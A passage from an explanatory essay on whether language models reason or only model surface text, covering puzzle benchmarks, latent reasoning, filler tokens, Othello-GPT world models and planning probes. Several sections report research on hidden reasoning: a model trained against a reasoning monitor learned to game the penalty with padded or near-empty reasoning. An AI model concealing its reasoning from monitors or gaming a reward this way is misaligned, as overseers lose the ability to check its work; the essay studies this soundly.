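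People fall for trick questions too, so a single failure of this kind isn't decisive. If a model kept failing after a warning that the puzzle had changed, that would be evidence against a general process. Equal accuracy on the original and on many new variations would be evidence for one, as long as the variations were not in the training data. Published variations soon get into that data, so it helps to generate problems automatically. The same work generated tasks this way that people find easy but tedious, and every model it tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, failed once the tasks were large enough.

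### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

In the most widely discussed test of this kind, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (*The Illusion of Thinking*, 2025) gave models four puzzles and gradually made them larger. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, so five disks take 31 and eight take 255, but the rule for finding the next move stays the same.

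When Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote out its reasoning first, it was almost perfect with five disks. It and other reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and soon solved none as more were added. Near that point they began to write shorter reasoning, even though they mostly had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve problems.

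Critics objected that the models ran out of space, which could explain failures on the largest puzzles. If each move takes about ten tokens, a 13-disk solution takes about 82,000, more than the limit of 64,000. The prompt also asked models to include full lists of moves in their reasoning. The Apple researchers have since dropped puzzles with more than 12 disks. But an 8-disk solution needs only about 2,500 tokens at that rate, and the models typically made their first illegal move at around move 40. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) avoided long answers by letting models play interactively, with up to eight disks, and the models' performance still collapsed.

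A steady rate of careless mistakes could explain much of the pattern. If a model gets each move right with probability p, then

P(solving N disks) = p^(2^N − 1)

DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the 8-disk puzzles, which corresponds to one mistake in about 150 moves. At that error rate it would solve only 3% of 9-disk puzzles, the size at which its performance reportedly collapsed. A sudden fall in the score can therefore happen without any change in how the model works. However, the error rate does show that the model followed the rule much less reliably than a computer program would, and a constant error rate doesn't explain why the model's reasoning got shorter.

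Other failures look sustained rather than isolated. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a small model, Qwen3-4B, attempting the seven-disk puzzle without a chain of thought. Its moves were legal up to move 22. It then put disk 5 on top of disk 3, kept listing illegal moves, and wrote at move 63 that all the disks had reached the last peg, although the puzzle takes 127 moves. The text kept the form of a solution after it no longer matched any possible position of the disks, much as the surface hypothesis would predict.

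The most serious error in Apple's original test was in River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor can be with another actor's agent unless their own is there. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) pointed out that some of the puzzles had no solution, because a boat for three cannot get six or more pairs across. Shojaee and colleagues later restricted their analysis to fewer than six pairs. When *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* used only solvable puzzles, models could get more than 100 pairs across.

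That leaves the puzzle with three pairs and a boat for two, which models mostly failed even though it takes only 11 moves. A model that averaged one mistake in 150 moves would have a 93% chance of solving it, so careless mistakes can't explain the failures. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the puzzle is rare on the web. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argues that solution length is a poor measure of difficulty, because each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, while other puzzles require searching through many options.

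We can separate these explanations with a puzzle that is unfamiliar but needs no search. Checker Jumping, in which red and blue checkers swap sides, comes fairly close to this when the prompt includes the algorithm. The models' accuracy collapsed at about the same point with or without the algorithm, which suggests that they had trouble carrying out an unfamiliar procedure, not just finding one.

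*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* also asked several models to write a program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, instead of listing all 32,767 moves. The models nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens. A correct program contains the general rule for solving the puzzle, but programming textbooks often print that rule, so a model may have recalled it. A correct program for a newly invented puzzle would be stronger evidence that the model had worked out the rule itself.

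### Unfamiliar games and open mathematics

Newer systems have done well on tests designed to make recall useless. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI system scored about 0.5%, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. By July, Claude Opus 5 had scored 30%.

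In September the foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, each from a different harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes its moves back. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which is the one to use for comparisons with other companies' models, and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. Both scores came out on the same day, so the difference is not progress over time.

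A rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months is hard to reconcile with the idea that models can only repeat what they have read. Developers may have trained their models on similar games, which would make the later scores less surprising. But players still have to work out each new game's rules from what happens on screen.

Open mathematical problems are a stricter test because there is no published solution to memorise. In October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with proofs that a computer can check, and warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Even if a new proof recombines known techniques, as most proofs by mathematicians do, choosing a combination that works is a large part of what we ordinarily call reasoning.

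These results are strong evidence that the whole system does more than surface language modelling. They are much weaker evidence about whether the model thinks before it writes, because such systems write long reasoning before they answer, and much of the thinking may happen in that text. The harness also contributes to the results, as Astra's two scores show. To find out what a model can do before it writes anything, researchers have to test it without written reasoning.

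### Answering at once

To answer the question "Which chemical element has an atomic number equal to the number of American states?", one first has to think of 50, and then of tin. If a model must answer immediately, the 50 never appears in its text. The model also can't rely much on words that occur together, because people rarely mention tin and the number of states in the same passage.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested recent models on questions with two or three steps like these. He tried to remove questions that a model could get right for the wrong reason, though he says his set was not very diverse. The strongest models could answer some of them without writing any steps. The higher-order hypothesis predicts this kind of result, since the model needs the intermediate answer but cannot write it down. A sceptic would need to find a shortcut, such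 as a popular answer that the model guesses whatever the first fact is. Changing only the first fact in a question is a good way to check for that.

In another Redwood Research post, Greenblatt found that without writing out its reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 could solve half of the competition mathematics problems that take a typical contestant about three and a half minutes. He estimated that the length of problem models can solve this way was doubling every nine months. The human times are rough because Opus 4.5 itself guessed them, with reasoning switched on.

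In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) gave 13 models two kinds of arithmetic problems to answer immediately. Some were chains of five to seven operations, such as ((8 + 5) × 3 − 4) × 2 + 9, and the others were products of two four-digit numbers. GPT-5.5 got 99.8% of the chains and 98.5% of the products right, much better than GPT-4 did on a single unfamiliar formula in 2023.

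There are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, so GPT-5.5 is unlikely to have memorised nearly all of their products. The researchers switched off its written reasoning but could not control how the provider ran the model, so the score depends partly on that setting working as described. A product also has seven or eight digits, which a model may write over several tokens, so "at once" doesn't always mean in a single pass. Even so, the results suggest that models can chain several steps together without writing them down, though they don't show how the network does the arithmetic.

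### Room to think in meaningless text

In another test, researchers insert filler, such as the numbers from 1 to 100, between the question and the answer. The filler is the same for every question, so it contains no information about the answer. If accuracy improves, the model may be working on the problem while it processes the filler.

The architecture allows this because the position that produces the answer can use whatever the network computed at the filler positions. But unlike a chain of thought, filler doesn't feed results back in as new words, so the number of layers still limits how many steps can build on one another. Filler therefore mainly helps with work the network can do in parallel.

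Models released before 2024 did not benefit from filler, but Greenblatt found that many later ones do. In a 2025 Redwood Research post, he reported that filler raised Opus 4.5's score on fairly easy competition math problems from 45% to 51%, a difference that chance would almost never produce. Repeating the question several times helped about as much as filler, but telling the model to expect filler and then leaving it out did not help.

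Baherwani and colleagues compared each model's accuracy with and without the numbers from 1 to 100. Each prompt included ten worked examples in the same format. These are five of the models:

| Model | Chain of operations, no filler | Chain of operations, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
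| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |

Opus 4.5 gained at least ten points on both tasks, while Qwen3-235B gained nothing. Opus 4.6 had the largest gain, 30 points on the chains of operations. However, the researchers could not insert the filler themselves for that model or for GPT-5.5, which may have distorted the sample.

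The type of filler also mattered, in ways that are hard to explain. Random numbers made Qwen3-235B worse at multiplication with no worked examples but better with ten. Lists of animals or fruits reduced Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication score from about 90% to nearly zero, apparently because the model stopped giving short answers and wrote at length. Filler can therefore change the kind of answer a model writes as well as how much it can compute.

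Filler can improve a model's answers without giving it time to work on the question. The researchers blocked the filler positions in Qwen3-235B from drawing on any earlier text, including the question. On multiplication without worked examples, the filler still improved the model's answers, though the model couldn't have been working on the sum at those positions. On a different task, counting variables in computer code, a probe could read the right answer from the filler positions more accurately when the filler was a list of animals, which also improved the model's answers the most. That fits with the model doing useful work at those positions, though a probe can't show that the model used it.

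Baherwani and colleagues also tested whether a model could apply a rule to an answer it had not written yet. They told Opus 4.5 to multiply two numbers but to write "N/A" if the product was odd. It followed the rule for 33.5% of the odd products without filler and 44.5% with it, and filler did not reduce its accuracy on the even products. The model could have followed this rule without computing the product, because a product is odd only when both numbers are odd, which their last digits show. For a rule about the remainder after dividing by 3, which takes more work, the score was 8.7% without filler and 10.0% with it, which was not a significant difference.

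### Solving one problem while writing about another

People can chat about one thing while working out another. A commenter on LessWrong proposed testing whether models can do the same. The model is told to think about how many times "r" appears in "strawberry" while it writes 50 words about the most important Welsh poet, without mentioning the letters, and then to give the number. If it does better than when it has to answer immediately, it may have been counting while it wrote about the poet.

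The comparison needs another control. Any 50 words might help in the way that filler does, and asking for the number afterwards repeats the question, which Greenblatt found can improve accuracy by itself. A fairer test would also give the counting problem, the same 50 words about the poet and the same final question to a second group of models, or to the same model in fresh conversations, without the instruction to think about the problem. Any improvement over this control would come from the instruction. The problem should also be new, since "strawberry" has become a famous example, and hard enough that the model often fails when it answers immediately.

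Baherwani and colleagues tested whether Qwen3-235B would learn to work on one school mathematics problem while writing about another. They gave it two problems and had it write out its reasoning for each. They rewarded it for answering the second problem correctly, minus a penalty for the share of its written reasoning that it spent on that problem. The model learned to write more and more about the first problem, which reduced the penalty without any hidden work. Deleting that text did not make its answers to the second problem worse.

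In another version, a separate model read the reasoning about the first problem and penalised anything relevant to the second problem. Qwen3-235B learned to write almost empty reasoning and still got 96.5% of the second problems right. Deleting this reasoning lowered its score to 94.4%, but replacing it with a single random token brought the score back up, which shows that the model needed some token in that position but not any particular one.

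This is evidence that the training did not teach Qwen3-235B to work silently on a second problem, but only weak evidence that models can't do so, because Qwen3-235B had easier ways to earn the reward. A clear advantage on the controlled version of the LessWrong test, across many kinds of problem, would be much harder to explain with the surface hypothesis. If the model showed no advantage even on problems it can solve silently when it has nothing else to write, that would suggest it can't work on one problem while writing about something else, though it could still think before it writes.

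## Searching inside the network for a model of the world

Besides testing a network's answers, researchers look inside the network for a model of the world. Much of this work uses games, street maps and simulated planets, because researchers know the true situation at every moment and can compare it with what they find in the network.

People use the term "world model" for many things, from video generators to learned simulators (Zhu, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, 2026). Here it means an internal representation of the states of some domain and how they change. Someone who says that a network has a world model may mean that the domain's states are decodable, so that a probe can read them from the network's activity, or that the network uses these states to choose its output. A stronger claim is that the represented states are coherent, which means they fit together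 as the real ones do, so that two routes to the same street corner end in the same state.

### A network that has seen only moves

Othello is a game for two players on a board of 64 squares. A player must place each new disc so that a line of the opponent's discs is trapped between it and another of the player's own. The trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of other discs, and a disc can change colour many times in a game.

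In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT only to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. It is built like a small language model, with eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can move. The network was not given the colours of the discs or any information about which squares are neighbours, such as C4 and C5.

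On new games, the network's first choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check whether it had memorised games, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it, which removed a quarter of all possible games. This copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only add up the numbers in an internal state with different weights, were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than on an untrained network. A probe with an extra layer was wrong only 1.7% of the time. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time on an untrained network, so most of the information must have come from the network's training rather than from the more complex probe computing the board itself.

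A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that a linear probe was enough if it classified each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Accuracy rose above 99% in the later layers. These categories make sense because the same rules apply whoever's turn it is. The first linear probes had failed because they used the wrong categories, so a failed probe is only weak evidence that a network lacks some information.

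### Editing the board

Suppose a row contains an empty square, then one of the opponent's discs, then one of the player's own. Playing on the empty square traps the opponent's disc, so the move is legal. If the middle disc were the player's, the move would trap nothing in that row. So if researchers make that change to the network's internal board, a network that uses the board should become less likely to choose the move, even though the list of past moves is the same.

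Li and colleagues made 1,000 edits of this kind. In each, they adjusted the network's internal state until the probe's reading of one chosen square changed. They had to repeat the adjustment in several layers, because later layers drew on unedited information and partly restored the original board. They then compared the network's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the edited board, counting as errors both the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it missed. The predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it.

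In another 1,000 cases, they edited the board into positions that no legal game can reach, and the average number of mistakes fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This result would be very unlikely if the network relied on remembered sequences of moves, because no legal sequence leads to such a board.

Nanda and colleagues made the same kind of edit by steering with a direction from the linear probe, one that means roughly "this disc is mine". This worked about as well as the more elaborate method, leaving 0.10 mistakes on average. They could also erase a disc by pushing the model's representation of its square towards "empty".

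The edits are much better evidence than the probes. The past moves determine the board, so a probe might partly recover it even if the network only stored the moves and never used a board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that probes could decode the board from a one-layer version of Othello-GPT, even though that network, unlike deeper versions, didn't use the board to make its predictions.

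*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports that seven different language models also learned the layout of the board when trained on Othello games.

### What a game record leaves out

An Othello record contains no description of the board, so the network had to infer the board from the moves. This is a counterexample to the idea that a network trained on sequences can learn only which items tend to follow which. Bender and Koller could still deny that the network has learned what the moves mean, because they define meaning in terms of what a speaker intends.

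Zhu points out that ordinary text, by contrast, is full of descriptions of events, actions and their consequences. A network trained on it therefore gets much more direct help in modeling the world, but it can also learn what people usually say about a situation without working the situation out.

An Othello record is also complete and accurate. Every token changes the board, and nothing else does. Newspapers and novels leave out most of what happens, and some of what they contain is false. Othello-GPT also had 20 million games to learn about 64 squares, while a language model has to learn about everything people write about. The experiment shows that next-token training can produce a world model, but not whether it has produced one in a chatbot.

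### A board built from narrow rules

A person following a game of Othello updates the board after each move. Othello-GPT can't do this within a forward pass because, as Nanda and colleagues explain, each update would have to happen in a later layer than the one before. A game can have up to 60 moves, and the network has only eight layers, so it has to work out the current board directly from the list of moves.

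Researchers who analysed Othello-GPT in 2024 found that it does much of this with narrow rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one neuron from that earlier work. It becomes active when someone has just played A4 while B4 and C4 are both occupied, and it then pushes the network towards classifying B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". The rule is sometimes wrong, and other parts of the network then have to correct it. It also works only in that part of the board, although the same pattern can occur elsewhere. The 2024 researchers' best guess was that the whole network is a bag of heuristics, though they could not rule out that it had also learned a compact procedure.

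Singh and colleagues automated the search for such rules. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts the neuron's activity from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

They then switched off the neurons that, according to the trees, detect one pattern that makes a square legal. For squares outside the middle of the board, this reduced the move's probability to below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions where that pattern made the move legal, compared with only 0.76% of positions where a different pattern did. The neurons therefore do what the trees describe, but the move usually kept more than 1% of its probability, so the network must have other ways of finding it.

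I don't think these findings show that Othello-GPT lacks a model of the board. The neurons in layer 5 respond to the contents of squares, which earlier layers have worked out. If the rules went straight from past moves to legal moves, editing the board would have had no effect. The network does seem to lack a general rule. It appears to have learned how trapping a disc works many times over, whereas someone who understands Othello knows that it works the same way in every row.

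The network also doesn't always need the whole board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, it often gets the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the board. Fewer squares are empty by then, and a move on any of them is more likely to be legal, so a simpler rule may be enough. But editing the network's internal board in these later positions changed the predicted moves to fit, reducing the average number of mistakes from 1.99 to 0.11. The network probably uses both the board and a simpler rule.

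Language models trained on ordinary text seem to do some arithmetic in a similar way. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) traced short sums through several models, including Llama 3. It found neurons that each respond to a simple numerical pattern and raise the scores of answers that fit it.

For example, a model could work out 47 + 85 this way. One rule might apply when the first number is in the forties and the second is in the eighties, and raise the scores of answers from 120 to 138. Another might apply when the numbers end in 7 and 5, and raise the scores of answers that end in 2. Only 122 and 132 fit both rules. A third rule, for a first number over 45 and a second over 80, might raise the scores of answers of at least 127, which would give 132 the highest total. None of these rules adds the two numbers, and none could find the answer by itself.

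A network like this can do well on familiar sums without using anything like the method children learn at school. But Nikankin and colleagues studied problems whose answers fit in a single token. Their finding may not apply to the four-digit products that GPT-5.5 gets right almost every time, because those would need far more rules of this kind.

### Legal moves without a map

Othello-GPT's low error rate does not by itself show that it has learned the game, because a model can make legal moves almost all the time without tracking anything. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop disks into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until every column is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of one in seven has no information about the board, but its moves are still legal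 in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full.

Vafa and colleagues prove that a model whose next-token predictions are exactly right in every state must have recovered the whole structure. But being nearly always right about the next move doesn't mean having nearly the right structure. Two different states may allow the same next move and differ only several moves later. They therefore test whole sequences of moves, in two ways:

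1. Compression: if two routes lead to the same state, the model should allow the same continuations after both.
2. Distinction: if two routes lead to different states, some continuations are possible after one and not the other, and the model should find them.

They score the second test by recall, the share of real distinctions that the model makes, and also measure precision, the share of the model's distinctions that are real. For compression there are no real distinctions to make, so any distinction the model makes is an error.

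Imagine a street with four intersections, numbered 1 to 4 from west to east. A taxi starts at 1 and can go east (E) or west (W). Suppose a model has learned this rule: the first move must be E, the move after three Es in a row must be W, and any other move can be either.

| Route so far | Taxi is at | Street allows | Rule allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | E | E |
| E | 2 | E or W | E or W |
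| E E | 3 | E or W | E or W |
| E E E | 4 | W | W |
| E W | 1 | E | E or W |
| E E W E E | 4 | W | E or W |

The rule is right in the first four rows, which cover every direct trip from the start. It goes wrong only when the taxi has turned back. E E E and E E W E E both lead to intersection 4, but the rule allows another E only after the second route, so it fails the compression test.

The rule gets half of the distinction test right. It captures that the taxi can go east twice from intersection 2 but not from 3, but misses that the taxi can go west twice from 3 but not from 2.

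Vafa and colleagues ran this experiment at full size, using taxi rides in Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections. They turned the rides into lists of directions and trained transformers, the type of network that language models use, to predict the next turn. The networks proposed a legal turn nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route. Probes also appeared to find the taxi's current location in the networks' internal states.

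Although the location was decodable, the compression and distinction tests showed that the networks were far from having the right map. Their states did not fit together as places in a city do. When the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the networks' routes, it contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. The networks also performed much worse when they had to take detours.

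The detours seem more important to me than the strange map. People draw bad maps of their own cities, straightening bends and leaving out streets, but they can usually recover from a wrong turn. A model that can't recover lacks a useful ability.

Training makes a difference, though. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version of the experiment, which trained an ordinary transformer for longer, on random journeys. The transformer completed 85% of new journeys legally even when the researchers replaced three quarters of its turns with random ones. But when two routes led to the same intersection and had the same destination, it continued the same way only 65% of the time.

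Vafa and colleagues found that Othello-GPT did well on the coherence tests when trained on random games but badly when trained on championship games. The championship version saw much less of what the rules allow, because expert players avoid most legal moves and the researchers had only about 140,000 expert games.

### Orbits without gravity

Coherence also matters when a network learns something new. Suppose we tell the taxi network that there is a café at the intersection it reaches by E E E, and then ask about the intersection it reaches by E E W E E. A network with a proper map should predict a café there too, because both routes lead to the same place.

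Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, turned this idea into a test that they call an inductive bias probe. Unlike an ordinary probe, it does not look at internal states. The researchers give each state a random label, train the network on a few examples, and see how it labels the rest. They repeat this with many sets of labels and measure two probabilities:

respects states = P(same label | same state)

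distinguishes states = P(different labels | different states)

The test needs both. A network that gave every intersection a café would score 1 on the first and 0 on the second.

Their best-known experiment used planets. They simulated many solar systems and trained a transformer to predict where the planets would go next. It did this very accurately, even for solar systems it had never seen. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, which by Newton's law is

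F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The network predicted the forces poorly. When the researchers searched for a formula that matched its predictions, they got a nonsensical law, and a different one for each sample of solar systems they tried.

One could object that the network didn't need to learn about force to do the original task. Johannes Kepler predicted the orbits of planets from the shapes of their paths, decades before Isaac Newton explained those shapes by gravity. A network that has learned Kepler's ellipses has learned something true about orbits, and we might call that a limited world model. On this view, the experiment shows that accurate prediction doesn't by itself lead to the deepest explanation, and few people would have expected it to.

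But Vafa and colleagues also tested the network more generally, using tasks that depended on the planets' positions, speeds and masses, and again found only a weak tendency to learn in terms of those quantities. They concluded that it had learned separate heuristics. More data of the same kind may not help. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), which tries to explain the failure, notes that the failure persisted in a network as big as GPT-2 trained on 20 billion tokens.

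In the same test, networks trained on Othello and then taught new tasks tended to treat two boards as alike if the same moves were legal on both, even if the discs were different. Their original training had required the board only for predicting legal moves. So although editing experiments show that Othello-GPT uses its internal board to predict moves, it may not be able to use it for much else. The higher-order hypothesis requires a representation that can serve many tasks.

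These networks learned only from taxi rides, planets or Othello. A chatbot has learned from physics textbooks and can state Newton's law, so we can't infer directly from these results what it would do. The results do show that a network can predict very well without a coherent model of the world.

### Networks trained on ordinary text

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for maps inside ordinary language models. They gave Llama 2 models many place names and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude. Other probes predicted dates for historical figures, works of art and news headlines. The probes worked well on examples that were not in their own training data.

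A surface modeller might have some of this information too. Newspapers mention Boston with Providence more often than with Phoenix, so a table of which names occur together contains a rough map. The probe may also supply some of the geography. When Gurnee and Tegmark left a country's places out of the probe's training data, the probe tended to put that country in roughly the right direction but at the wrong location.

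To show that a model uses its internal map, researchers could change where the map places a town, then ask the model about the town's climate, time zone and nearest big city. If all the answers changed to fit the new location, it would be hard to explain them as separate facts that the model had learned to associate with the town's name.

Other evidence suggests that models track objects through a story. For *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas (2021) trained two existing language models further on simple texts, such as instructions for pouring coloured liquids between beakers. A person who reads the instructions can work out what each beaker contains, even if the text doesn't say. Probes could recover some of this information from the models' internal states. When the researchers replaced part of a state, the text that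 followed changed in the way they predicted.

This is closer to ordinary language than Othello, and it again shows that the models use what the probes find. But the stories were very simple, and the probes were far from perfect. In their Othello paper, Li and colleagues say the evidence shows that models encode the situation "at least weakly".

In most stories, a reader is also unsure about some of the facts, and the theory of belief states covers this case. A belief state summarizes everything so far that helps predict what comes next, so going back to the full history wouldn't improve the prediction. For the hidden coin discussed earlier, the belief state is the probability of each possible coin.

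Suppose a cat is in the kitchen, the hall or the bedroom, and each is equally likely. We hear a noise that it makes with probability 0.8 in the kitchen and 0.1 in each of the other rooms. By Bayes' rule, our belief is now (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Next, the cat may move to either of the other rooms, with a 10% chance for each. The chance that it is in the kitchen becomes

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.66

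and each of the other rooms gets 0.17. Because the three numbers always add up to 1, we can draw any belief as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about one room. Each noise and each chance to move shifts the point.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Adam Shai and colleagues used this picture to predict the geometry of a transformer's internal states. They trained a small transformer only on the symbols produced by a process with three hidden states. The possible beliefs about those states form a fractal inside the triangle. A linear map from the network's internal states to the triangle reproduced the fractal.

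Such a specific shape would be hard to explain if the network had learned only which symbols usually follow which. For another process, Shai and colleagues found that the network's internal states distinguished between some beliefs that predicted the same next symbol and differed only about later ones. Similarly, a sentence about a woman putting her keys in a drawer and one about her putting them in her bag may both end with a full stop, but the difference matters when she needs the keys. Training a network to predict only the next token can therefore make it keep information that it will need only later. However, these results come from linear maps, so they show that the beliefs can be decoded from the network's internal states, not that the network uses them.

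### Training networks to be more coherent

If ordinary training doesn't reliably produce coherent states, a different kind of training might. Teoh and colleagues argue that attention is part of the problem, because a transformer that can look back at any earlier token can predict text well without compressing what has happened into one summary. They added a second task to next-token prediction, in which a small extra network predicts the transformer's next internal state from its current state and the next token. This is possible only if the current state contains whatever else the next one depends on. They prove that a network that did both tasks perfectly would have belief states.

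They compared this method on the taxi data with ordinary training and with multi-token prediction, which trains a network to predict several coming tokens at once:

| Training | Legal journeys | Legal journeys with detours | Same continuation after two routes to one place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 97.0% | 85.0% | 65% |
| Several tokens | 98.1% | 95.0% | 64% |
| Next token and next internal state | 98.7% | 95.0% | 71% |
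| True map | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Predicting the next internal state gave the most coherent network, but the improvement was modest, and multi-token prediction did just as well on detours. The reconstructed map looked more like Manhattan and had fewer errors, but it still contained some impossible streets.

Predicting several tokens can also introduce errors. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, give an example with two routes, A to C to E and B to D to E. Training a simple model to predict two steps ahead also strengthened the link from A to D, which was not in the training data. C and D both lead to E, so training the model to get from A to E through C also favoured D. On a street map, that link would be a road that doesn't exist. Their remedy resembles Teoh's in tying the predictions to the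 internal states that the network actually reaches later.

*From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* (Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner, 2025) shows that a network can learn an exact world model from actions alone. The researchers used planning problems in which each action has conditions that must be true before it can be taken, and makes certain facts true or false. For example, a door might have to be unlocked before it can be opened. They trained a transformer on sequences of such actions and extracted a full set of rules from it, which ordinary planning software then used to solve new problems.

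The transformer that worked best used a form of attention that favours the most recent relevant event. This suits the task, because whether a door is locked depends on the last time someone turned the key. The training data also included impossible sequences, labelled as such. Language models rarely have such examples in their training data, because people seldom write down what can't happen.

For ordinary text, the benefits so far are small. Teoh and colleagues trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. Predicting internal states raised average accuracy on standard multiple-choice tests from 58.8% to 59.2%, and the gains were not consistent across the tests.

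Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, instead changed the network's input. They built abstract worlds in which some facts follow from others. For example, if moving left from 2 leads to 1, and right is the opposite of left, then moving right from 1 must lead to 2. When they gave a network every state along a path, it learned the paths but couldn't infer the missing facts. When they hid the states in between, so it had to work out the combined effect of two moves, it inferred an average of 96% of the missing facts for three kinds of rule. It still couldn't learn that repeating a move several times leads back to the start.

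They found a similar effect in language models that they trained further on facts about families. Some models were trained on sentences like "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera", and others on sentences like "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". The models trained on the second kind of sentence named people's grandparents correctly 73% of the time, while the others almost never did.

The second kind of sentence nearly states the answer, so the test partly measures whether a model knows what "grandparent" means. In the abstract worlds, Detkov and Thomson could remove such hints, and accuracy then fell from 92% to 50%, still far above chance. Neither kind of sentence taught the models to infer that Dana is Ines's child.

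Networks also did worse on facts that took more than one step to infer. In one abstract world, a network trained on two-move paths got 95% of facts right when they followed directly from what it had seen, but only 49% when it first had to infer another missing fact. Training on four-move paths raised the 49% to 95%.

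## Reading future words from a model's internal states

A plan concerns words that a model has not written yet, unlike Othello-GPT's internal board, which describes the moves so far. One way to look for a plan is to train a probe to predict those words, or some property of the whole answer, from an early internal state. If the probe succeeds, what the model will write may already be settled.

### A few words ahead

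After "Madison Square Garden is located in", a model will probably write "New York City". When it is about to write "New", its internal state at "in" may already contain information about "York". In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) looked for such information in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. They tried to use the state at a single token to recover up to four of the tokens that followed.

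Their best method copied that state into a second run of GPT-J to see whether the model would continue as it had in the original run. The second run had an unrelated prompt, made up of ten vectors that they had trained to bring out the information in the state. With states from the middle layers, this method recovered the token after next more than 48% of the time, compared with 20.1% for a table of which token usually follows which. The very next token, however, was easiest to recover from the last layer.

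This is weaker evidence of foresight than it may seem, because the researchers also gave the second run the tokens in between, so it already had "New" when it predicted "York". Their linear probes, given only the copied state, were right about 25% of the time, not much better than the table, at the layer where the other method did best.

Future words were also easier to recover in predictable text, where planning is least necessary. The researchers tested only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. Among these, they recovered the token after next 95% of the time when the model was at least 90% confident, but only 26% when its confidence was below 30%.

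### The whole reply from the prompt

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, tried to predict much more. They recorded a model's internal states when it had read a prompt but not yet written anything, and then let it write its full reply. They trained small neural networks as probes to predict six properties of the reply from those states:

- its length in tokens
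- the number of steps in a solution to a maths problem
- which of four animals would appear in a story
- which of five answers the model would choose after explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer to a hard question would be correct (they call this "answer confidence")
- whether it would take the right side on a factual claim

For Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the rank correlation between predicted and actual reply length was 0.85, where 1 would mean the probe put every reply in the right order. For the number of reasoning steps, it was 0.82. When the researchers trained a probe on one collection of prompts and tested it on another, the correlations fell to 0.64 and 0.66. The probes did better than random guessing on the other four properties.

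Dong and colleagues tried to rule out one shortcut. If a prompt asks for a yes or no in either English or French, a probe that detects the language can distinguish "oui" and "non" from "yes" and "no" without any information about the decision. The researchers therefore told models to explain first and answer later, so that the first word of the reply would not reveal the choice.

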